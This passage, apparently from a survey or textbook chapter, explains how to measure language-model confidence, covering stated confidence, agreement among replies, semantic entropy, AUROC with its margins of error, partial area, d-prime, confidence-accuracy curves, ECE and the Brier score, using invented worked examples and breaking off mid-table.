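A model that has just written an answer may state high confidence partly because the answer is already in its context. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried to avoid this by asking for confidence first. They showed science questions, ten at a time, to three models from 2024 and asked each model how many of the ten it could answer correctly. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt.

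Averaged over nine combinations of subject and difficulty, GPT-4o's ECE was 23.2 points when it stated its confidence in each answer and 13.2 with the new method. The new method changes two things. The model estimates how many of ten questions it gets right instead of giving a confidence for each one, and it makes that estimate separately from its answers. When GPT-4o answered ten questions and estimated its score in the same reply, its ECE was 17.9, so about half of the improvement came from asking for a count. For the other two models, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all the improvement came from separating the estimate from the answers.

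The method worked best on hard questions. On college biology, where all three models got about 90% right, it made Llama and Claude too cautious and raised their ECE from 1.4 and 4.2 points to 17.1. It also produces only one number for ten questions, so it can't be used to identify which answers are wrong or to calculate an AUROC for single answers.

*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before it answers each question. This takes about ten tokens and reduces the computation needed to estimate confidence by more than 92% compared with methods that answer first. A system could use the score to pass a hard question to a stronger model without first generating a long answer. However, because the score is given before the model answers, it can't be used to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

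### Using phrases instead of numbers

People rarely attach percentages to what they say, so some researchers have models choose a phrase. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) used prompts that offered "I am very sure", "I am sure" and "I am not sure". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven levels from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1, so that "somewhat high" counted as 0.67. These values are arbitrary, and different ones would change the ECE but not the AUROC, as long as the phrases stayed in the same order.

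A prompt that gives the model a fixed list of phrases also ranks them by confidence, but that ranking is much harder to establish when a model hedges in its own words. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied whether models use phrases such as "I think" consistently, even if not in the way people do. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For every sentence, they sampled further replies and counted the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged these shares over all sentences containing a given phrase to get the phrase's value for each model and set of questions.

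These values predicted the agreement for new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 when the sentences came from the same set, and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different set. Plain statements differed consistently from hedged ones, but the order of the hedges changed from one set to another. When Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, the rank correlation between sets was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Among the hedges alone, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.27.

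Liu and Cohan compared the phrases with agreement among replies, not with the right answers, so their results don't measure how well hedges identify errors. The results do show that a table converting a model's hedges into percentages is unlikely to stay accurate when the questions change. Recording only whether a sentence contains a hedge would be safer, but it leaves just two levels of confidence.

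### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives the same answer every time, it is more likely to be right than if its answers keep changing. To turn this into a score, researchers ask the same question *K* times, with a setting that lets the replies vary, and find the most common answer. Then

agreement = (number of replies that give the most common answer) / *K*.

The method needs only the text of the replies, but it takes *K* times as much compute as generating a single reply. It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and gives that mistake a perfect score.

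Counting is easy when the answer is a letter or a number. With free text, the program has to recognize that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, handles this by grouping the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. If *q*ⱼ is the share of replies in group *j*, then

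semantic entropy = −(*q*₁ log *q*₁ + *q*₂ log *q*₂ + …).

The entropy is zero when all the replies mean the same and grows as they spread over more meanings, so low entropy counts as high confidence. Suppose six of ten replies name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.90. If the other four replies had named four different cities, it would be 1.23, although the agreement would still be 60%. Mistakes in the grouping also affect the score. For example, if the judge fails to match two wordings of the same answer, the model looks less certain than it is.

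Del and colleagues studied how the number of replies affects the AUROC. They gave three open reasoning models 17 sets of questions, drew ten replies to each question, and repeatedly picked one, two, five or eight of the ten at random. They tested three scores: agreement among the replies, the average confidence stated in the replies that gave the most common answer, and the mean of these two.

| Subject | Score | 1 reply | 2 replies | 5 replies | 8 replies |
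|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
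| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In every group of subjects, combining the two scores from only two replies worked better than using either score alone from eight replies. The exact weighting made little difference, as long as both scores counted. Needing only two replies is useful because each reply from a reasoning model can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

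Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. With two replies, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, and adding the stated confidence ranks the answers within each group. Del and colleagues also found that the two scores' rankings differed most when there were few replies, which is when combining them helped most.

The mathematics figures are less certain than the others because they give equal weight to three sets of questions, one of which has only 60 problems. Across a row, the answer can change as well as the score, because the most common of eight answers isn't always the answer in a single reply. Some of the change in AUROC may therefore come from a change in which answers are right.

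### Which method works best

The ranking of methods on the same questions depends on the model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared methods on 99 trivia questions. For a DeepSeek model, the AUROC was 0.956 for stated confidence, 0.920 for P(True) and 0.765 for agreement. For Anthropic's Sonnet, P(True) was highest at 0.959, followed by stated confidence at 0.937 and agreement at 0.790. A combined score had the highest AUROC for DeepSeek, at 0.973, but for Sonnet it scored 0.926, below both P(True) and stated confidence.

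DeepSeek made only nine errors, so the small differences could easily be chance. The poor performance of agreement is harder to attribute to chance, because the effect was large and appeared in both models. It may be typical of questions that are easy for a model, where nearly all the replies agree and the score barely distinguishes one answer from another.

The results were different for harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the strongest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence did best on a second measure, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged as more answers are accepted from most to least confident. This average was 0.30 for stated confidence and 0.44 for agreement. With 50 questions, the uncertainty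 was too large to rank the methods reliably on either measure.

Stated confidence is a reasonable starting point because it takes little computation and works with every model. When there is enough compute for a second reply, the results of Del and colleagues support combining stated confidence with agreement between the replies. Either method still needs testing on the model and questions in use.

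### Replies with no readable number

A program usually extracts the stated confidence number from the model's reply, but sometimes it finds none. When GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 problems from a mathematics competition, the program found a readable confidence for only three, so any result for stated confidence on that test is based on those three problems.

The failures can depend on small details of the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee varied the wording of their questions but kept the request for confidence the same. With one wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score in 0.2% of its replies when judging whether film reviews were positive, and in 0.6% when identifying the topics of news articles. With three other wordings, the share ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the task. Averaging over all the wordings would have given 60% to 70%, which could be mistaken for a moderate problem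 spread evenly over the test. They excluded any combination of model, task and wording with less than 80% readable replies, and they recommend reporting the share for each combination.

Leaving out replies without a readable confidence score changes which answers the analysis covers, as leaving out refusals does. In Kim and Kang's experiment, one model's long answers often reached the length limit before the model gave its probability, so long answers were more likely to lack a score. Comparing the accuracy of replies with and without a readable score is a simple way to check whether leaving some out matters.

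A program that accepts any number when it can't find a labeled confidence score can do more damage than one that records no score, because it may pick up a date or a quantity from the answer. Kim and Kang's program took the first number between 0 and 1 when it couldn't find the label. This happened for 331 of 19,604 answers, and leaving them out made almost no difference to the results. Clear instructions prevent some of these problems. In a pilot test by Dai and Wang, about 8% of replies gave a range such as "85–90" or a number with a decimal point until the prompt asked for an integer.

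### What a report has to state

"We measured the model's confidence" is not enough for anyone to repeat a test. Drawing on the experiments above, a report needs at least these details for each kind of score:

| Score | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Token probability | The full text before the answer; which tokens count as the answer; how the probabilities are combined; for multiple choice, whether they are divided by the total for all valid letters |
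| P(True) | The exact prompt; which variants of "True" and "False" count, and how; whether the answer appears as the model's or the user's |
| Stated number or phrase | The exact prompt, scale and labels; whether the request comes before, with or after the answer; the rule for extracting the reply; the share of unreadable replies for each model and prompt; any values given to phrases |
| Agreement | The number of replies; the sampling settings; the rule for deciding that two answers are the same; which answer receives the grade |

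Every report also needs to state the exact model version and the languages of the question, the answer and the confidence prompt. A count of how often each score occurs takes little space and shows whether a few round numbers dominate. If the researchers keep the full replies, others can apply a different extraction rule without rerunning the model.

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend repeating any result about stated confidence with at least two differently worded prompts. Kim and Kang advise comparing stated confidence with token probability on the same answers and calculating a margin of error for the difference. In 13 of the 20 combinations of model and question set they tested, changing the prompt changed which method had the higher AUROC, but both results were clear enough to rule out chance in only 8.

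## Drawing the ROC curve and computing the area under it

Researchers can draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve once every answer has a grade and a confidence score. The name comes from radar detection, where the method began. The curve shows how many correct and how many wrong answers a user would accept as the required confidence goes down.

Suppose someone accepts only the answers whose confidence is at or above some threshold. The *hit rate* is the share of all correct answers that pass, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of all wrong answers that pass. Computer scientists often call these rates the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. System A, the invented model with 750 correct and 250 wrong answers, has four confidence levels, which give four thresholds.

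| Threshold | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 550 | 80 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 680 | 160 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 750 | 250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the error rate among accepted answers. At the 90% threshold, 80 of the 250 wrong answers pass, so the false-alarm rate is 32%. But 630 answers pass in total, so the error rate among accepted answers is 12.7%.

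The ROC curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with straight lines joining the points. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that no answers pass. Uninformative scores produce a diagonal line from corner to corner, because lowering the threshold lets in correct and wrong answers at the same rate. Scores that perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones produce a line that runs straight up the left side and then across the top.

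### Counting pairs and adding trapezoids

One way to compute the area under the curve (AUROC) is to compare every correct answer with every wrong one and find the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence, counting ties as half. For System A, that makes 750 × 250 = 187,500 pairs. Each correct answer at 99% outranks the 230 wrong answers at lower levels and ties with 20, so it scores 230 + 10 = 240. The same calculation applies to correct answers at the other levels.

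| Confidence of the correct answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers below | Wrong answers tied | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 230 | 20 | 300 × 240 = 72,000 |
| 90% | 250 | 170 | 60 | 250 × 200 = 50,000 |
| 70% | 130 | 90 | 80 | 130 × 130 = 16,900 |
| 50% | 70 | 0 | 90 | 70 × 45 = 3,150 |
| **Total** | **750** | | | **142,050** |

Dividing 142,050 by 187,500 gives an AUROC of 0.758.

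Measuring the area gives the same result. The region under the straight lines consists of a triangle and three trapezoids, and the area of each is its width times its average height. From left to right, the areas are 0.0160, 0.1360, 0.2624 and 0.3432, which add up to 0.7576.

The two methods give the same result because of how ties are drawn on the curve. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on models that predict where species live, explains that without ties the curve is a staircase. It goes up one step for each correct answer and right one step for each wrong answer, so the area under it measures how many pairs have the correct answer ranked higher. A group of tied correct and wrong answers moves the curve along the diagonal of a rectangle. Half of the rectangle lies under the curve, so each tied pair gets half credit.

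### Changing the numbers without changing the order

Only the order of the scores affects the curve. If System A reported 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 99%, 90%, 70% and 50%, the same answers would pass at each step and every point would stay where it is.

Recalibration can therefore correct the percentages without changing the AUROC. Replacing System A's four confidence levels with the accuracy at each one (93.8%, 80.6%, 61.9% and 43.8%) would reduce its expected calibration error on these answers from 7.3 points to zero and leave its AUROC at 0.758.

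Correcting a model's confidence scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged only if the new scores keep every level distinct and in the same order. A correction that turned both 99% and 90% into 87% would create new ties and remove a point from the curve. One that lowered confidence only on mathematics questions could change the order of the answers and therefore the AUROC.

### Scores with few distinct values

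About 20% of System A's pairs are ties, and a finer score might put them in either order. The AUROC would be 0.858 if the finer score ranked every correct answer above the wrong answers now at the same level, and 0.657 if it ranked them all below. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from four levels of confidence where in that range the AUROC would fall.

Merging confidence levels usually lowers the measured area. With only two labels, "high" for 90% and above and "low" for the rest, System A's AUROC would be 0.707. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), who describe a free program for ROC analysis in *pROC*, warn that joining only a few points with straight lines consistently underestimates the true area.

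When nearly all answers have the same score, the AUROC depends on the few that don't. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683 for small models that gave 87% to 97% of their answers the highest confidence, so most of the ranking came from the other 3% to 13%.

A model that states only a few distinct confidence values gives users few thresholds to choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values when judging whether film reviews were positive, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold raised accuracy to 98.7% but required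 rejecting 39.7% of the answers.

Merdjanovska and colleagues made the confidence scores finer-grained by using the probabilities of the digits in the stated number. If the model writes "95" but also gives some probability to 8 as the first digit, the score is slightly below 95. This method produced at least 630 different values on each of four sets of questions. A user could then reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. The average AUROC across the four sets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so AUROC alone would have given little reason to make the change.

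The area also depends on how a program joins the points. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence scores using a related curve, which plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Agreement among four replies ranked first, with an area of 0.808, when the points were joined by straight lines, but last, at 0.683, when they were joined by steps. On an ROC curve, a straight line at least represents results a user could get by accepting a random fraction of the tied answers.

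### The margin of error

A different set of questions would have given a somewhat different AUROC. The first step in estimating how different is to compute, for each correct answer, the share of wrong answers it outranks, again counting ties as half. For System A, this share is 96% for a correct answer at 99% confidence, 80% at 90%, 52% at 70% and 18% at 50%. The average over all 750 correct answers is the AUROC. The second step is to compute, for each wrong answer, the share of correct answers that outrank it, with ties counted the same way.

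*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* gives a formula by DeLong and colleagues that uses the variance of each set of shares:

standard error = √(*V*correct / *N*correct + *V*wrong / *N*wrong),

where *V* is the variance and *N* the number of answers in the group. For System A, the variances are 0.058 and 0.049, so the standard error is √(0.058/750 + 0.049/250) = 0.0165. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from 0.725 to 0.790.

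The formula divides each variance by the number of answers in its group, so the smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. The intervals below use System A's AUROC and variances with different numbers of answers.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 250 | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| 975 | 25 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
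| 9,900 | 10 | 0.62 to 0.89 |

With only 10 errors, collecting ten times as many correct answers hardly narrows the interval. The last two intervals should be even wider, because 1.96 is too small a multiplier for a group of 10.

Many papers report an AUROC and the number of errors but no interval. For these cases, the same article gives a formula by Hanley and colleagues that assumes a typical shape for the curve. If *A* is the AUROC, then

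standard error = √( *A*²(1 − *A*) / [(1 + *A*) × *N*correct] + *A*(1 − *A*)² / [(2 − *A*) × *N*wrong] ).

This gives 0.0158 for System A, close to the 0.0165 from the full data. It also gives an interval of about 0.78 to 0.97 for GPT-6 Sol's AUROC of 0.872 on the rheumatology patient descriptions, where the model made 12 errors in 52 cases.

Another common method is the *bootstrap*. A program randomly draws a new sample from the original answers, putting each one back after drawing it, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. It computes the sample's AUROC and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, drew 10,000 samples for each model. They sampled correct and wrong answers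 separately, so every sample had the original number of errors.

Some published AUROCs establish little because their bootstrap intervals are so wide. In the study of 33 models on exam questions, Cacioli also calculated an AUROC for each model in each of six subject groups. The median number of errors per model and subject group was 20, and the median interval was 0.202 wide. Claude Opus 4.6 made only eight errors in the humanities, where its AUROC was 0.704, with an interval from 0.421 (worse than chance) to 0.940 (nearly perfect).

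A narrow bootstrap interval doesn't always mean the AUROC estimate is reliable, because the bootstrap can only resample errors already in the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC for natural science was 0.485, with an interval from 0.470 to 0.497. This could happen if every error had the model's top confidence score. Resampling identical errors adds no variation, so the interval would be narrow even with only a few errors.

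When a model makes no errors, there are no pairs to count, so its AUROC is undefined. This happened in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), where one model got every question right.

These intervals also leave out the variation between repeated runs of the same questions. Freyer and colleagues ran their questions three times. Jev, the model that chooses from fixed options, gave the same answer all three times for 98% of the questions, but exactly the same probability for only 45%. The probability changed by about 0.015 on average between two runs, which is enough to reorder answers with similar scores.

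### Two curves that cross

Two models with the same accuracy can have their errors in different parts of the ranking. Suppose another model, System B, also gets 750 answers right and 250 wrong.

| Stated confidence | System A: correct / wrong | System B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 / 20 | 300 / 5 |
| 90% | 250 / 60 | 150 / 85 |
| 70% | 130 / 80 | 150 / 80 |
| 50% | 70 / 90 | 150 / 80 |

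System B's curve goes through (0.02, 0.40), (0.36, 0.60), (0.68, 0.80) and (1, 1). Its pairs score 128,625 out of 187,500, which gives an AUROC of 0.686. System B is clearly worse than System A by this measure.

But someone who accepts only answers at 99% confidence would do better with System B. Both systems have a hit rate of 0.40 at that level, but only 5 of System B's accepted answers are wrong (1.6%), compared with 20 of System A's (6.3%). Chance would not easily explain this difference, since the 95% intervals for the error rates are 0.7% to 3.8% for System B and 4.1% to 9.5% for System A.

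System B's AUROC is low because its answers are almost equally accurate at the three confidence levels below its top one: 64% are right at 90% confidence, 65% at 70% and 65% at 50%. System A's accuracy falls steadily from one level to the next, which helps a user who wants to accept more than the top group. The two curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 0.12, with System B having the higher hit rate below that point and System A above it.

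Real models can also have the same AUROC but different error rates at high confidence. Freyer and colleagues tested 13 decision models, which choose from fixed options as Jev does, on 1,273 questions from a US medical exam. Clef and Mercury Decide both had an AUROC of 0.865. Of the answers they gave a probability of at least 0.90, Clef got 3.37% wrong and Mercury Decide got 7.39% wrong. This comparison is less controlled than the invented one, because overall accuracy and calibration also affect the error rate above a fixed probability.

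The number of answers above the cutoff also matters. Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models, but it gave a probability of at least 0.90 to just 199 answers, and only 6 of those (3.0%) were wrong. Solar Decide Flash gave a probability that high to 752 answers, and 96 of those (12.8%) were wrong.

### Measuring only part of the curve

If a user can accept very few errors, most of the ROC curve describes thresholds that the user would never choose. The *partial area* is the area under the curve over a limited range, such as false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.10. In that range, the area is 0.024 for System A and 0.038 for System B. Perfect scores would give 0.10, and uninformative scores would give 0.005.

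These small numbers are hard to interpret, so Robin and colleagues include a formula by McClish that puts them on the familiar scale from 0.5 for uninformative scores to 1 for perfect ones:

standardized partial area = ½ × [1 + (partial area − uninformative area) / (perfect area − uninformative area)].

System A scores 0.60 and System B scores 0.67, the reverse of their ranking by AUROC. Lineup researchers also use partial area, because their curves usually end at a low false-alarm rate.

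Partial area is less precise than full area because it depends on fewer answers. Robin and colleagues illustrate this with 141 patients who had bleeding around the brain. They compared ways of predicting which patients would do badly, and wanted few false alarms. For false-alarm rates up to 10%, a neurological scale had a partial area of 3.1% of the whole square, with an interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. A protein in the blood had 3.0%, and the difference could easily have been chance. For hit rates above 90%, the scale had 4.3% and the protein 1.4%, a difference too large to put down to chance. Anyone who chose the range after seeing both results could have argued either that the scale was better or that there was no clear difference, so researchers should choose the range in advance, according to how people will use the scores.

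The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to explain. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the curves give hit rates of 0.25 for System A and 0.42 for System B. At 0.20, they give 0.57 and 0.51. But neither system has a threshold at exactly these rates. To get System A's false-alarm rate down to 0.05, a user would have to accept only a random five-eighths of its answers at 99% confidence. When scores have few levels, the actual points are therefore worth reporting next to any value read from the lines between them.

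### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory offers an explanation for the shape of the curve. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, apply it to a witness who sees a single suspect. The face produces a memory signal, which is usually stronger if the suspect is guilty. Some innocent people resemble the culprit and some culprits are hard to remember, so the signals for innocent and guilty suspects form overlapping bell curves. The witness identifies the suspect if the signal is above a level called the criterion. Higher criteria separate low confidence from high confidence.

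Suppose the signal that produces a language model's confidence score follows one bell curve for correct answers and another for wrong answers. A threshold cuts through both curves. The share of the correct-answer curve above the threshold is the hit rate, and the share of the wrong-answer curve above it is the false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low traces the ROC curve.

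If both bell curves have the same spread, the *sensitivity index* *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 means that they overlap completely. Any single point on the ROC curve is enough to calculate it:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies below one standard deviation above its average.

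System A's *d′* is 1.15 at the 99% threshold, 1.09 at 90% and 0.96 at 70%. If the spreads for true and false claims were equal, *d′* would be the same at every threshold, apart from chance. A value calculated at one threshold can therefore depend on the researchers' choice of threshold. Dai and Wang used this kind of calculation in their study of confidence scales and reported results for cutoffs of 0.90 and 0.95.

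Unlike *d′*, the area under the measured points doesn't depend on an assumption about bell curves. Wixted and Mickes show that one procedure can have the larger area while another has the larger *d′*. They recommend using the area to make practical decisions, and measures such as *d′* to test theories of memory.

### What the slope shows

To check whether the spreads are equal, researchers plot *z*(hit rate) against *z*(false-alarm rate). If both distributions are bell curves, the points fall on a straight line:

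*z*(hit rate) = *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate) + intercept.

The slope *s* is the standard deviation of the signals for wrong answers divided by the standard deviation for correct answers. A slope below 1 therefore means that the signals vary more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

The line that best fits System A's three usable points has a slope of 0.89. The smooth ROC curve for that line has an area of 0.775, slightly more than the 0.758 under the straight segments, which is consistent with the warning about curves with few points. System B's points don't form a line. The slope is 0.30 between the first two and 0.71 between the next two, so a single *d′* would describe System B badly.

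When the spreads differ, a common replacement for *d′* is *d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × intercept, where *s* is the slope. Two models with the same *d*ₐ have the same area under their smooth curves but can have different hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose both have a *d*ₐ of 1.2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80, and their slopes are 0.78 and 1.18. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first model has a hit rate of 42% and the second 26%. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the first has a hit rate of 86% and the second 91%. A low slope helps users who accept only the most confident answers, because confidence in correct answers is widely spread and extends further above confidence in errors.

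Those slopes are close to the lowest and highest that Cacioli found on trivia questions in the corrected July 2026 version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. The confidence score was the average log-probability of each answer's tokens.

| Model | AUROC, trivia questions | Slope, trivia questions | Slope, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.792 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.833 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
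| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.760 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.847 | 1.18 | 1.30 |

The points for each model lay very close to a straight line, and the models ranked in the same order by slope on both sets of questions. The slopes mean that scores varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in two of the models, and more for wrong answers in Llama-3-8B-Base. For Gemma-2, the scores of correct and wrong answers had about the same spread on the trivia questions but not on the other set.

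Cacioli's earlier study, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, suggested a simpler pattern, with slopes all below 1 (0.52 to 0.84) for three of these models. One proposed explanation was that correct answers range from well learned to barely right, so their scores vary more than those of wrong answers. Llama-3-8B-Base's slope on the trivia questions rose from 0.78 in that study to 1.18 in the later one. The grading program had missed 30% of the correct answers, but this can't be the main reason for the change, because the slope was already 1.18 before Cacioli corrected the grades.

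The more likely cause is how the two studies grouped the scores before drawing the curve. The earlier study divided the range of scores into 20 bins of equal width, some of which held very few answers, while the later one used eight bins with equal numbers of answers. With the old grades, Mistral's AUROC also differed between the studies, at 0.713 and 0.855. Computing an AUROC from continuous scores doesn't require bins, because a program can compare every pair directly. A slope usually depends on the bins, so researchers should report which bins they used and check whether other bins give a similar result.

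## Plotting accuracy at each level of confidence

Someone reading a single answer wants to know how often answers with that much confidence are right. An ROC curve doesn't give this figure, but a *confidence-accuracy characteristic* (CAC) curve does. Mickes, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis*, proposed the curve with judges and jurors in mind. It plots

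accuracy at a confidence level = correct answers at that level / all answers at that level.

The lineup version counts only identifications of suspects, not fillers, while the version for language models counts every graded answer. System A's curve has four points.

| Stated confidence | Correct / all answers | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 / 320 | 93.8% | 1.4 points |
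| 90% | 250 / 310 | 80.6% | 2.2 points |
| 70% | 130 / 210 | 61.9% | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 70 / 160 | 43.8% | 3.9 points |

Each point shows the accuracy of only the answers at that confidence level. Of all System A's answers at 90% confidence or above, 87.3% are right, but that figure includes the more reliable answers at 99%, so it is higher than the accuracy at exactly 90%.

A CAC curve works with any ordered scale. If System A used "very sure", "sure", "fairly sure" and "unsure" instead of its four percentages, the accuracies would be the same. A *calibration curve*, or reliability diagram, needs confidence as a percentage because it compares each point with the diagonal where confidence equals accuracy. System A's four points all lie below that diagonal, so it is overconfident at every level.

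The standard error at each confidence level is √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*), where *A* is the accuracy and *n* the number of answers at that level. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) applies this formula to 275 responses from the 1996 eyewitness study by Juslin, Olsson and Winman. Witnesses who were about 95% confident were right 88.7% of the time, with a standard error of 3.4 points. Those who were about 35% and 55% confident were right 50.9% and 52.6% of the time, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.9 points, so the 1.7-point difference between them could be due to chance.

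The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Another dataset in the same report has 573 responses that apparently came from only nine witnesses, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Claims from the same long reply are not independent either. The formula also fails when every answer at a level is right, because it then gives a standard error of zero.

### The average gap and the choice of bins

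The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a calibration curve to one number. For System A, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5.25, 9.35, 8.10 and 6.25 points. Weighted by the share of answers at each level, they average

0.32 × 5.25 + 0.31 × 9.35 + 0.21 × 8.10 + 0.16 × 6.25 = 7.3 points, or 0.073.

This calculation uses one bin for each confidence level. Researchers with more finely graded scores have to choose which answers to group into each bin, and that choice can change the result. System B, whose ROC curve crosses System A's, is an example of how much the result can change.

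| Bins | ECE of System A | ECE of System B |
|---|---|---|
| Four, one for each confidence level | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Two, for 90% and above and for the rest | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| One, for all answers | 0.073 | 0.039 |

System B is about equally accurate at 90% and 50% confidence, so it is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 50%. Putting these answers in one bin lets the errors cancel, which lowers its ECE. System A's ECE stays the same because all its gaps are in the same direction. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports the same pattern as System A in a version of Laya, an open model that chooses among options supplied by the user. Its accuracy was above its confidence in every bin, by 21.4 points on average, and every way of binning the answers gave an ECE of 0.214.

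Overconfidence on one kind of question can also cancel out underconfidence on another. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested another version of Laya on 1,065 synthetic questions and found an ECE of 0.073. But the model's confidence was 22 points too high on questions with twelve options and 5 points too low on those with three to five. When they computed the ECE separately for four groups of questions, it averaged 0.143.

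Part of that increase is noise, because ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the share of correct answers in a bin will differ somewhat from the model's average confidence there by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error. One of the four groups had only 25 questions. In simulations by Khan and Misri, a perfectly calibrated model could reach an ECE of 0.20 on a group that small, compared with about 0.05 on the group of 681. A perfectly calibrated model with System A's spread of confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.016 on 1,000 answers and 0.05 on 100.

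Binning can make a model look better calibrated than it is. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a version of ECE that uses squared gaps, the binned error is never larger than the true error when data is unlimited. A small sample can have the opposite effect and make calibration look worse than it is.

Combining answers from several question sets can hide differences between the sets, even in a very large test. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 for Jev over 279,925 answers from 22 sets. The average ECE over 33 sets, some of which had yes-or-no questions, was 0.074.

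When a model states its confidence in round numbers, many answers share the same value, so a small change in the bins can move a large group of answers at once. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a set of exam questions differed by about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. If a model states only a few different values, giving each value its own bin avoids the problem.

### The Brier score

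The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 99% confidence adds 0.98 to the sum, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25.

The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a short calculation separates them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out for confidence scores with a limited number of values. Take all the answers with confidence *p*, and let *q* be the share of them that are correct. Their average squared error is

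*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the error that would remain if the model had stated the right percentage, and it is small when nearly all or nearly none of the answers at that level are correct. Averaging over all levels, weighted by the number of answers, gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

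*Reliability* is the average of (*p* − *q*)², so a lower value is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. *Uncertainty* is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, and doesn't depend on the confidence scores.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
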